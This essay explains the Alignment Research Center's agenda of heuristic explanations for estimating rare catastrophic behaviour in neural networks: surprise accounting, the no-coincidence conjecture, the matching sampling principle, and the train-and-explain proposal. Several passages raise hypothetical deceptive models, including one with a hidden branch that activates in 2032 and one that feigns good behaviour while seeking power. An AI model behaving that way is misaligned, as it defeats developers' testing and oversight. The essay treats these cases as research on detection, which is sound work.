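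The comparison is much rougher for trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, includes one with 10 parameters that picks the second-largest of two numbers. It fails about once in 13,000 tries. In ARC's explanation, checking the signs of the 10 parameters and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits. Comparing pairs of coefficients in four regions of the input space takes another 4 bits. In two more regions, the coefficients have to be equal to within about one part in 2,048. Checking this takes around 22 bits, which brings the total to about 40.

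Nobody measured how much optimization training applied. ARC judged that the total surprise of 40 bits "plausibly matches" it, because training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal. The only firm figure is an upper limit, the number of bits in the weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, the limit for this network is 320 bits, eight times the total surprise. An explanation with a total surprise above the limit has clearly missed something, but a lower total doesn't show that the explanation is complete.

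The number of regions in a network grows exponentially with its depth, so an explanation that checks them one by one would soon need far more bits than the weights contain. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region of a network with 32 parameters, which it believes it more or less fully understands. It also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it.

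### When the best explanation is a lookup table

Some of what a network does may have no reason beyond memorization. Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of that behavior if no other explanation has a lower total surprise, even though the table only lists inputs with their outputs.

Suppose a network gives the correct seven-digit phone number for each of a million people. Seven random digits take about 23 bits to record, so a table of all the numbers takes about 23 million bits. If the phone company assigned the numbers at random, no shorter description can reproduce them. Suppose another network correctly multiplies any two numbers from 1 to 1,000. A table of the products would also have a million entries, but if the network uses a general method of multiplication, describing the method should take far fewer bits than listing the products.

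Language models do both. In Matolcsi's example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons for this lie in American history, not in GPT-2, so an explanation of the network has to take the fact as given. A network that stores much of its training data will need a long explanation, because unrelated facts can't be condensed into a rule. This is a strong objection to explanations much shorter than the network, but a weaker one to explanations of about the same size, since the network also has to use its weights to store the facts.

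A more serious drawback of lookup tables for safety is that their entries give no information about inputs outside the table. A record that the model behaved well in each of a million tests is also a lookup table, and it would not reveal a model that will start misbehaving in 2032. Matolcsi worried that if some facts can be taken as given in an explanation, nothing would prevent the model's good behaviour from being one of them.

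ARC replied in 2026 that an explanation should rest on the simplest facts available. A tiny set of parameters can represent that "Obama" follows "Barack", whereas the claim that a model always behaves nicely when asked is about as complicated as the model itself. An explanation that derives the good behaviour from simpler facts and the model's internal workings should therefore be preferable to one that assumes it. This seems right for a model that plans and reasons internally, because its behaviour could be derived from that planning and reasoning. ARC has not yet tested this idea and intends to do so only after it can explain networks in settings with no real-world data.

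### Separating structure from noise

Surprise accounting requires someone to choose a reference class. Information theory has more general ways to measure how much pattern something contains. Mike Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center in 2026, describes two of them as part of the center's current best guess about how to express structure.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than storing the whole sequence.

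A typical sequence of a million coin flips has nearly the highest Kolmogorov complexity possible for its length, although "a million coin flips" describes everything important about it. Sophistication corrects for this by measuring, roughly, the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. For the coin flips, that set contains all strings of a million bits. A very short program can describe this set, so the flips have low sophistication.

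A string of a million bits with 750,000 ones in random places can be described in two parts. A short program describes the set of all million-bit strings with that many ones, and about 811,000 more bits pick out the one string. The program captures all the structure in the string, and the additional bits are random-looking noise. An estimator for neural networks needs a similar separation of structure from noise. If the explanation describes a class of networks in which the given network is typical, the estimator can use methods that work for typical members of that class.

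The circuit shows how this connects to surprise accounting. Specifying an arbitrary circuit of that shape takes 45 bits, but only 22 if we already know that its two halves mirror each other. Knowing this pattern saves 23 bits, which is exactly its size as an explanation.

The same circuit could also be described by its position in a list of all circuits of this shape that always output TRUE. This also saves bits, but it only restates the behaviour that needs explaining, and a computer might have to test some 35 trillion candidates to recover the circuit. A limit on running time excludes such descriptions but allows the mirror pattern, from which a computer can reconstruct the circuit almost instantly. The limit also helps because Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication are impossible to compute in general, but versions that allow only programs that finish within a set time are computable.

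Winer's example is AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself, without any training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would determine all its weights. AlphaZero is therefore very simple by Kolmogorov's measure, however many weights it has. But recovering the weights from this description means repeating the whole training run, and the description by itself doesn't usefully explain how the trained network chooses a move.

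Winer suggests that the explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. The shortest takes as long as training. The longer ones would directly contain knowledge that the shortest would have to rediscover by playing millions of games.

*Competing with sampling* sketches how an estimator could use an explanation that is a compressed description of the network. The estimator would first check that the explanation unpacks quickly into the network, then apply an estimation method designed for programs with no pattern left to compress. The hope is that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also have allowed a shorter description.

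None of this is a working method yet. Winer calls the ideas half-baked and admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He adds that continued failure to find one it does fully understand would be a "huge red flag".

### An explanation as large as the network

ARC accepts explanations as large as the network itself, although a natural objection is that such an explanation only replaces one incomprehensible object with another. In its 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC envisages a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters for a network with a trillion parameters. That explanation would serve for typical questions about the network, but a very specific question that takes n bits to state might need up to n more bits of explanation.

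If the aim is to compute a bound, I see no reason why this size should be fatal.

An algorithm can work through a trillion numbers, and running the network once already involves doing so. The explanation removes the need to go through 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs, which no algorithm could ever do.

The drawback is that people can no longer check the explanation by reading it. A reader might notice that a short argument overlooks a mechanism or includes a step that doesn't follow, but nobody will notice such errors by reading a trillion numbers.

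Researchers have recently recovered some of this by reading networks directly, but probably not enough. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023. With newer AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a preliminary figure of roughly 90% for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, but warns that the old and new percentages are not directly comparable.

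Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that a complete understanding of a network is hard to guarantee even when its individual neurons make sense. A neuron that responds to pointed objects could be part of a harmful plan when it fires together with one that responds to socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. A person inspecting one pair per second without sleep would need about 1,500 years to check them all, and a harmful combination might involve more than two neurons.

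Computers can do part of the checking. If the explanation is a compressed version of the network, a computer can unpack it and confirm that every weight matches. Developers can also compare the estimates with test results for behaviour that is common enough to sample. Neither check shows that the explanation is complete. A compressed version can reproduce every weight and still contain a pattern that nobody has found, and an explanation can predict common behaviour well but omit the mechanism behind a rare catastrophe.

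People would therefore have to trust the process that produced the explanation. Winer says some people ask whether ARC is in effect training a second model that it knows to be honest, and he thinks this description is "very loosely correct". The second model's honesty would have to come from how it was built, because it would be no easier to read than the first.

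## Whether an explanation no larger than the model must exist

Nobody has proved that every network has an explanation of about its own size. ARC's confidence that one exists comes from the no-coincidence principle, the idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Timothy Gowers proposed it to explain why mathematicians firmly believe some statements they cannot prove. If 11% of the digits of π were threes instead of 10%, there ought to be a reason people could understand, even if it fell short of a proof. Nobody has seen a hint of such a reason, so mathematicians expect 10%.

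Some strange-looking patterns turn out to be real. Of the 24 odd primes below 100, 13 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 and only 11 leave a remainder of 1. In a certain sense, this lead persists among larger primes. Mathematicians have a heuristic reason for it, but their only proofs assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture.

Gowers's principle sets no limit on how long the reason may be. ARC adds that, in the right formal language, the reason is not much longer than the fact it explains. Its standard example is the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes. A proof, if anyone finds one, will probably be very long, but the heuristic argument takes only a few lines. The estimated number of twin primes up to N is about N/(ln N)², which grows without bound as N grows.

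While Matolcsi worked at ARC, the team went through many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a short heuristic reason for them to be true. The most worrying exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of four, one can fill a square grid of that width with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but the team found no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is either false or true for a simple reason that everyone has missed. Matolcsi, who finds the general principle dubious but not absurd, thought this was an awkward belief to base an alignment agenda on.

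If each of 1,024 statements has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and Hilton says the principle does not require a reason for those ten. It applies when such coincidences turn up much more often than chance predicts. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of the 1,024 statements. By the same reasoning, a fact that takes k bits to specify starts to need a reason when its probability is far below 2⁻ᵏ.

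### A version precise enough to be false

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found that some researchers shared its intuition and others didn't, and that the principle was hard to debate because it was informal. In 2025, ARC researcher Eric Neyman therefore proposed a formal version in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

Neyman's conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so the whole circuit reshuffles the possible strings of bits. Let R be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. R has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

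Suppose n is 20. About a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If R shuffled strings at random, each of these inputs would have about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), about the same as the chance of 1.5 million coin flips all landing heads.

Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns the n zeros at the end of the input into n ones. Neyman suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers, each containing n gates that act on three bits. For n = 20, specifying such a circuit takes at most about 231,000 bits, so there are at most about 2^231,000 of them. The probability of a circuit having the property by luck is about 2^−1,500,000, which is far too small for luck to produce it among that many circuits.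 Any circuit with the property should therefore have some structure that accounts for it.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that someone could always point this structure out. More exactly, there is an algorithm V, the verifier, which takes a circuit R and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time (no longer than some fixed power of the circuit's size), and meets two conditions:

- For every R that has the property P, there is a π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
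- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Without the second condition, V could accept everything. With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. This is because P can encode very hard questions. Given any circuit B with n input bits and one output bit, we can build R so that it leaves its last n bits unchanged when B outputs 1 on the first n bits, and flips them when B outputs 0. Then R has the property P exactly when B never outputs 1. If V made no mistakes, every circuit B that never outputs 1 would have a short proof of that fact, namely π.

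Allowing some mistakes lets V accept good reasons that aren't proofs. Suppose R leaves the first n bits unchanged and has no visible structure in the other 2n. Then only 2ⁿ cases are relevant, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of ending in n zeros, and the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. Some of these circuits have property P for no further reason. V has to accept them, so it must also accept similar circuits that lack P.

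ARC first asked why an ordinary circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. But many natural kinds of deep random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so this behavior isn't surprising. A verifier could also do well by testing a few random inputs and ignoring π. ARC then asked why a circuit with 2n input bits and n output bits never outputs all zeros. This made sampling useless, but random circuits of this kind still didn't behave like random functions, so ARC switched to reversible circuits, which apparently do.

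Even if the conjecture is true, it will not settle whether explanations can be as small as the network. A polynomial bound would allow a trillion-parameter network to have an explanation with a trillion trillion parameters. ARC thinks the conjecture probably also holds for advice whose length is quasi-linear, meaning proportional to the circuit's size apart from logarithmic factors. This stronger claim is the one that matters for safety, and like the weaker one, it is unproven.

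### What would refute the conjecture

To give an example of a circuit that has the property for no reason, one would first have to know that it has the property, which for a large circuit normally requires knowing a reason. Neyman describes how one could instead prove that every verifier misses some circuit with the property, without identifying the circuit. Proving the conjecture may be harder still. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Researchers might still find a verifier that very probably works.

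Hilton writes that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if the property were common among random reversible circuits, because it would then not be a coincidence. If the conjecture failed for a deeper reason, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and turn to other research. If someone found a verifier that worked by clever sampling, ARC would reword the conjecture, because such a verifier would meet the conditions without explaining anything.

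There is little evidence so far. ARC generated some small reversible circuits with the property, and according to Neyman the reason they had it was evident from looking at them. Small circuits have little room for hidden structure, so this is weak evidence about large ones. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, given one extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms. This could count against the conjecture as well as for it, because there are only finitely many circuits of each size. If the verifier's error rate could be reduced efficiently enough, it would make no errors and NP would equal coNP.

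In the notes *refuting NCP*, an outside sceptic expects the principle to hold for many "squishy systems" (roughly, compressible ones) but not in general. ARC could accept that result if trained networks were always squishy, but it would need a separate argument that they are, since it could no longer appeal to a general law about mathematics.

### Random neural networks as a baseline

Reversible circuits don't look much like neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out which random networks could replace them. The networks' outputs on different inputs must be nearly independent, because otherwise a property that seems outrageous might be common.

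Suppose two inputs produce signals with correlation k at one layer of a very wide random network. At the next layer, the correlation is f(k), where f depends on the activation function σ, the function that each unit applies to its incoming signal. If the signals start out uncorrelated, then

f(0) = (E[σ(z)])² / E[σ(z)²],

where z follows the standard normal distribution. This is zero only if σ(z) averages to zero.

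For ReLU, f(0) is 1/π, so a correlation of 0 rises to about 0.32 after one layer. It reaches 0.49 after two layers and 0.60 after three, and with enough layers it approaches 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore responds to different inputs in much the same way. Subtracting 0.399, the average of ReLU(z), from every unit's output makes the correlation fall instead. A correlation of 0.5 drops to 0.43 at the next layer, then 0.36, and continues towards zero. The S-shaped function tanh already averages to zero, so it needs no adjustment.

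Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, for nonlinear activation functions and suitably scaled weights and inputs, the correlations shrink toward zero with depth exactly when σ(z) averages to zero. Their proof uses an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width. They show only that the remaining dependence shrinks polynomially with width. For reversible circuits it is exponentially small, and a network might have to be exponentially wide to match that.

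They then state a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The surprising property is that no input makes all n outputs negative. They are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

As written, however, the property is too common. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so a random network should have about one such input. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks will have none. No verifier could accept all of these and still reject 99% of random networks. This looks easy to fix by having the property concern only the first half of the outputs. A random network should then have about 2^(n/2) inputs that make all of that half negative, and having none would again be an outrageous coincidence.

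The theorem about correlations does not depend on this detail. Researchers can use the theorem to work out what to expect from a network without structure, which they need to know before they can call anything a coincidence. Whether the coincidences have short explanations remains an open question.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC needs an estimator that returns a number, not just a verifier that accepts or rejects. The full statement of the matching sampling principle specifies how accurate that number must be.

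An architecture is the layout of a network without its weights. θ denotes the weights, |θ| their total size, and |π| the size of an explanation. M is the complete network, including the catastrophe detector, and Time(M) is the time one run takes. μ is the true average of M's output over random inputs, and v is the variance of that output. The Alignment Research Center first attempted to state the principle as follows.

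For every architecture, there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π with |π| ≤ O(|θ|) such that, for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²).
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − μ)² ≤ ε²v.
3. G is mechanistic.

The O means "up to a constant factor". Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs (10,000 if ε = 0.01) takes time Time(M)/ε², and the average of the results has an expected squared error of ε²v. So the estimator has to be at least as accurate as sampling in about the same amount of time.

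The estimator comes before the weights in the order of quantifiers, so nobody can tailor it to one network. "All weights" includes weights chosen by an adversary. The explanation may depend on the weights, but it comes before ε, so the same explanation must work for both quick, rough estimates and slow, precise ones.

Ordinary sampling satisfies the first two conditions on average without using an explanation. The principle is interesting because of the third condition, that G be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but informally it means that G deduces its answer from the network's structure, and ARC's rule of thumb is that G draws no random or pseudorandom samples. Without a formal definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle in general, though researchers can test particular estimators against it.

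ARC's practical reason for limiting |π| is that it wants to train the explanation alongside the network, and updating the explanation should take no longer than updating the network. Its philosophical reason is Gowers's principle that an object with far more non-redundant structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence. Everything in π follows in principle from θ, which the estimator already has, but π records structure that the estimator would not have time to work out.

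ARC has hardly tested this limit. In the cases it reported solving in 2025, the weights were random and π was empty. It had also partly solved a case with a very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, where π contains tables of coefficients. Those tables fit within the limit as long as 1/ε², the number of samples to match, is smaller than the width of the hidden layer.

### Why the explanation cannot just give the answer

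The first attempt has a loophole. The explanation could just be the number μ, which the estimator could then output. This would satisfy the conditions on size, time and accuracy without describing the network.

ARC closes the loophole by splitting the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. For the engineering assistant, c might be the kind of project and x the details. Each context has its own average output μ(c) and variance v(c), taken over random x. The estimator now receives c as well, and the accuracy condition becomes

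average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))² ≤ ε² × average over c of v(c).

The explanation π is written before c is known. If c is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, too many to list in an explanation proportional in size to the network. To do well on a random one, the estimator needs something more general, which ARC expects to be a description of how the network works. The limits on size and time otherwise stay the same, and this is the version ARC is willing to defend.

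It does not require accuracy in every context. Some networks could treat the context c as a program and run it on x. An explanation written before anyone chose c could not describe that program, so the estimator would have to analyse the worst possible program without the explanation's help.

Even the averaged version is very ambitious. It applies to an architecture that can run any program for up to a million steps, with θ as the program. One estimator would have to handle all such programs, given a suitable explanation of each. ARC shows that a solution for this one architecture would give a solution for every architecture. In a variant, the program is the random context and the estimator gets no explanation. Given enough time, it would have to find the right answer for every program, probably by searching for structure itself. ARC calls this "arguably bold".

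### Questions that someone chose

Developers ask "How often does this model cause a catastrophe?" because the answer matters, so it is not a random question. An estimator that does well on average over random contexts may do badly in the context they care about.

Suppose c is 20 bits long, which gives about a million contexts, and that in nearly all of them the network outputs 1 on 1% of inputs. The average variance is then about 0.01. If the estimator must be as accurate as averaging 10,000 samples, its average squared error can be at most about 0.01/10,000, or one in a million. Now suppose that in one context, which could be the one where the model takes harmful actions, the network always outputs 1 but the estimator returns 0. If the estimator is exactly right everywhere else, its average squared error is just under one in a million, so it still meets the requirement.

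Developers could drop the context and build the catastrophe question directly into M, but that brings back the loophole. A π that satisfies the conditions certainly exists, because it can contain the probability, even though nobody knows what to write in it.

The 2026 reply to Matolcsi, by a researcher who had recently returned to ARC, allows up to n extra bits of advice for a question that takes n bits to pick out. This fits the counting argument for coincidences. Among 2ⁿ questions, we would expect the estimator to be wrong on some through bad luck that has only a 2⁻ⁿ chance, and picking out such a question takes about n bits.

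For the catastrophe question, n could be large. If the detector is a network with a trillion 16-bit weights, specifying it could take up to 16 trillion bits. Adversarial training selects the question further each time it adjusts the input distribution, which could add to n. The total could still be comparable to the combined size of the model, the detector and the program that generates the inputs, so the extra advice need not make the explanation unmanageable. Finding advice that makes the estimate accurate for the developers' particular question is harder, because the allowance of n bits limits the advice's length but provides no method for finding it.

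### Advice that the estimator cannot check

In Neyman's conjecture, the verifier must reject almost every random circuit, no matter what advice comes with it. The matching sampling principle has no such requirement, so the estimator may use π without checking it.

ARC defends this choice with an extreme case in which the network has no structure. Suppose each setting of the weights gives an unrelated random function (a random oracle) whose outputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Someone then searches all the settings and picks the one whose average output is furthest above one half.

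Suppose θ has 1,000 bits and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible inputs. A typical setting of θ gives an average within about 0.0005 of one half. The most extreme of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings should give about 0.518. This excess arises by chance, because there are so many settings, and has no mechanism behind it.

With 10,000 runs, sampling would estimate this average to within about 0.005. A mechanistic estimator that computed 10,000 of the outputs would still guess one half for the rest, as with Wu's 20-bit circuit, so it would return almost exactly 0.5. That is off by about 0.018, more than three times the typical error of sampling. To match sampling, the estimator would need π to include the claim that this θ happens to have an unusually high average of 0.518, which it has no quick way to confirm.

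ARC considers the unverified statement acceptable because it accurately reports how θ was selected. Training could select θ in the same way if it tried many random candidates and kept an unlucky one. An algorithm that tracked the search could record that fact but could not give a short proof of it. In the version of the principle for trained networks, the accuracy guarantee comes from the process that writes π, so G does not need to check π.

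A version with verifiable advice would have to allow the estimator more time,

O(|θ| × Time(M)/ε²).

In the example, the extra factor of 1,000 would allow ten million runs, enough to run the model on all million inputs and compute the average exactly. For a network with a trillion parameters, the factor would be at least a trillion, so matching 10,000 samples would take as long as about 10¹⁶ runs. ARC doesn't expect this to be feasible in practice, which is one reason it prefers the version without verification.

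That preference makes a false explanation much more dangerous than it would be if π could contain only structure that the estimator had checked. A process that wrote a reassuring but false π could produce a reassuring but false estimate, and the principle implies only that a good π exists.

### Can one principle support the whole programme?

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, thought heuristic explanations were a useful idea but objected to making them the foundation of everything else. He saw only loose, associative arguments for giving them that role. He compared ARC's plan to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from cellular automata, which are simple grid-based programs. In his view, the programs may be interesting, but a diagram in which all of physics follows from them is not evidence that it does. He also wanted ARC to make guesses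 about real networks, but ARC had no proposal for, say, which quantities an explanation should treat as independent when an image network recognises the random texture of a cat's fur.

Jacob Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda that he had read since the work on heuristic explanations began, and did not claim to have fully rebutted it. He was comfortable defending the broad claim that explanations of networks should be mathematical and not depend on stories that humans find convincing. He was less attached to ARC's specific ideas about what form the mathematics should take, and thought that ARC had concentrated too much on the most specific of them. This is a sizeable concession, because even if the broad claim justifies looking for formal explanations, it gives no reason to think that every network has one of about its own size.

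Vaintrob later changed his mind about part of this. He had thought ARC was trying to merge logic and statistics, two subjects that merely happen to use simple models in similar ways. A conversation with Aaronson, and further thought about the no-coincidence principle, persuaded him that circuits do connect the two. One circuit might always output 0 because it looks for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and there are none, which takes logic to explain. Another might almost never output 100 zeros because it scrambles its input like a hash function, and explaining that takes statistics. A general account of surprising behaviour in circuits would have to cover both kinds of explanation.

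Vaintrob still expects the most ambitious versions to fail, partly because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that for any given system of axioms, some true statements have no proof. A circuit whose behaviour depended on such a statement might never have a complete explanation. This objection is weaker against ARC than against someone who wants proofs, because a heuristic reason can be convincing where no proof exists. He would rather see ARC study particular kinds of system in detail than pursue universal claims about logic and cryptography.

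ARC has since made bolder claims. When Matolcsi worked there, its researchers were willing to treat some logical facts as empirical regularities, such as a chess queen being worth about nine pawns. That made it harder to answer his worry about taking a model's good behaviour as given. According to the 2026 reply, ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a chess model 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, the estimator should be able to deduce that figure more accurately than someone could by playing out a number of games. ARC would still accept brute facts about data from the outside world. The new position answers Matolcsi's worry for systems like chess, but it relies even more heavily on the no-coincidence principle. It is also easier to test, because ARC can no longer attribute a failure in such a system to empirical regularities.

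Vaintrob's other reason for doubt is cryptography. Someone can build a circuit whose surprising behaviour has a reason that nobody can recognise without a secret key. A short explanation may still exist, since the key may be only a few hundred bits long, but anyone other than the circuit's builder would have to find it.

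## Whether the explanation can be found during training

Developers can use an explanation only if they can find it, and the basic form of the matching sampling principle is only a claim that a good one exists. Trying every possibility would be infeasible, because an explanation the size of a large language model has far more possible values than a 256-bit key, which has 2²⁵⁶. The Alignment Research Center also has a version of the principle, called "train and explain", that limits the time it takes to find a good explanation.

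### An algorithm that watches training

A training algorithm T starts from a random seed s. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the examples T uses at each step, so it also determines the finished weights, θ = T(s). In the new version, an explaining algorithm E uses the same seed to produce the explanation, π = E(s). For every architecture there should be an estimator G such that every T has an E with

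Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

G must still be mechanistic and take no longer than sampling. The limit on its error is the same as before, except that the average now runs over seeds as well as contexts:

average over c and s of (G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − μ(c, s))² ≤ ε² × average over c and s of v(c, s).

Here μ(c, s) and v(c, s) are the average and variance, in context c, of the output of the network trained from seed s.

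With the seed, E can follow every step of the training run. Suppose training gives the 2032 model a hidden feature for the year and later connects three checks to it. Someone who had only the finished weights would have to discover that the checks share a cause, but E could record each connection as it forms. ARC also sees watching training as its defence against networks whose finished weights obscure how they work.

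ARC expects that if T has limited time or memory, an E with the same limits can find an adequate explanation. If neither has limits, T can pick the worst possible weights and E can pick the most helpful explanation, which is the same as the basic version.

Like the average over contexts, the average over seeds allows rare failures. The estimator could be badly wrong about one training run in a million and still meet the requirement. A developer that trains its largest model only once would have to trust that the estimator was not badly wrong about that run.

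### What a doubling of cost would mean

If E takes as long as T, the total cost of training doubles. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers it "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". A developer whose model takes three months to train would need either six months or twice as many processors. With a fixed budget, it would have to train the model with half the computation and would probably get a weaker model. Matolcsi described the hope as finding the explanation for an affordably small percentage of the training cost.

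The O in the formula hides a constant, so the formula does not guarantee that finding an explanation would at most double the total computation. An E that took 50 times as long as training would satisfy it, though few developers would pay for that. The formula does rule out an E whose running time grows faster than training time. If finding an explanation took Time(T) to the power of 1.1, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would need 10²⁷·⁵ operations to explain, about 300 times as many, and the ratio would be higher for larger models. Christiano wrote in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training does.

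E also has to be present from the start of training. Developers first train a base language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then train it further for particular uses. Matolcsi asked what would happen if a developer kept building on a base model from years earlier, whose training nobody had watched. As he understood ARC's view, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the developer to train a new model from scratch.

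Even with a new model, nobody knows during the first stage of training which behaviours will matter later. ARC proposed explaining why the model predicts text well, in terms general enough that further training could turn this into an explanation of any particular behaviour. Matolcsi thought this was possible in theory but very daunting.

### Why finding an explanation might be no harder than training

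Christiano argued in an early ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, that given a formal definition of a good explanation, finding one would be an ordinary search problem. A computer could score candidate explanations and look for better ones, much as training looks for better weights.

He began with the crudest kind of training, which tries every possible setting of the weights. If the explanation has no more bits than the model, trying every explanation takes no longer than that training.

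A slightly more realistic method makes small random changes to the model and keeps those that improve it. Suppose an improvement takes 20 bits to specify, so that training finds one after about a million tries. If the old explanation was good and updating it also takes 20 bits, E will need about a million tries too. But if the update takes 40 bits, E will need about a trillion. The argument therefore requires that each step of training add no more to the explanation than to the model. Developers use gradient descent, which calculates which way to adjust every weight. Christiano thought that if the requirement held for random changes, it would very plausibly hold for gradient descent too.

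An explanation can be longer than the rules it explains, as in the Game of Life, so Christiano compared search costs instead of sizes. He found the resulting conjecture plausible and knew of no clear counterexample, but he had no strong argument for it in the worst case.

He also considered the objection that ARC was hiding the whole difficulty of alignment in the words "finding explanations". He replied that alignment researchers usually struggle even to define what they want, so a well-defined search problem would be progress even if it proved intractable. This reply depends on having the definition, and ARC still has no formal account of what makes an estimate mechanistic.

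Christiano compared finding explanations with the simpler task of learning to distinguish actions that keep people safe from actions that merely tamper with the sensors. If no efficient algorithm could learn this even from perfect labels, that would be a bigger problem than failing to find explanations. He suspected that a proof that this task is tractable would more likely than not suggest how to prove that finding explanations is tractable too.

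In 2026 Christiano cited the history of mathematics as evidence. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand, so he hopes that gradient descent can likewise explain what it finds. The analogy is encouraging but loose, because mathematicians can choose to study phenomena that look explainable, whereas gradient descent keeps anything that improves the model's score, even if it is hard to explain. His estimate of less than 50-50 applies to this step.

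### Facts that come from the world

Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, gave its ambitious plan about a zero chance of succeeding, though he says his colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20%. He worried most about empirical regularities, which are facts that an explanation has to take as given, such as "Obama" following "Barack". ARC's preference for simpler facts is meant to prevent an explanation from also taking the model's good behaviour as given.

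A hypothesis can account for a model M's perfect test record without explaining anything about M. One example is the hypothesis that inputs are drawn at random but redrawn whenever M would misbehave. No sensible learning method would adopt this hypothesis, because stating it requires a full description of M, which makes it too complicated.

This rules out treating the good behaviour of a complex model as a brute fact, but it still allows an explanation to assume simple facts that are true during training and stop being true later. For example, "the year is never 2032" is very simple, fits all of the training data, and implies that the harmful branch of the 2032 model never runs. A complete explanation of the network would still include that branch, so developers could ask what happens on inputs with later dates, but they would have to think of asking or use an input distribution broad enough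 to include those dates.

ARC had hoped to postpone the issue by working first on networks that involved no real-world data. In a 2025 reply to Matolcsi, one of its researchers conceded that no realistic use for alignment could avoid the issue, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. Developers can define an input distribution exactly by using another neural network to generate inputs from random numbers, but that network would also have learned from real data, and someone would have to explain it too.

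### Apples, the Moon and gravity

Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. Gravity explains both, so an objective that rewards deeper explanations would push E to rediscover Newton's theory. Matolcsi thought this would be catastrophic for the plan, because E could use far more computation than training did on things the model never worked out, and run out of computation before it reached anything related to deception.

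An objective that never rewarded deeper explanations would fail in the opposite way. If a model behaves well in tests because it is seeking power and pretending is a good strategy, the objective must reward E for capturing that reason as well as the good behaviour.

ARC considered using the catastrophe detector C to guide the explanation of M. E would treat M and C as one large network, explain why it rarely reports a catastrophe, and work backwards from C to the parts of M that matter. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no actual plan for working backwards.

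A reader suggested that the objective for finding E could mirror training, which somehow memorises "Obama" while compressing facts about falling objects into a general rule. Such an objective might leave unexplained exactly what the model had memorised. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, because training keeps whatever makes the model perform well, while E has to explain scheming even when it has no effect on performance, without also explaining countless other details that have no effect either.

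ARC no longer requires E to choose between parts of the network, since the explanation is now supposed to cover all the structure that training put there. Facts about apples and the Moon belong to a separate model of the data, which has to learn only enough about the world to predict how well the network performs. ARC expects this to include everything the network could have learned. ARC acknowledges that deciding which facts this model should contain is still a problem of dividing effort.

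This deals with the example, since a model of the data can contain two facts without anyone deriving Newton's laws. But E now has to explain everything that training built into the network, most of which has nothing to do with safety, in about the time training takes. Matolcsi feared that E would use its budget on the wrong things, whereas under the new plan the budget may be too small for a complete explanation. ARC accepts that its changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to the agenda's earlier steps.

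### Calculators, search engines and people

An AI system may run code, search the web and talk to people, but its weights don't contain the reasons these things work. ARC earlier proposed that an explanation should contain as much information about them as the model has learned. Matolcsi could not reconcile this with ARC's aim of explaining how often the system actually succeeds. If a model relies on a search engine that is often wrong, an explanation limited to what the model has learned would account for successes that never happen.

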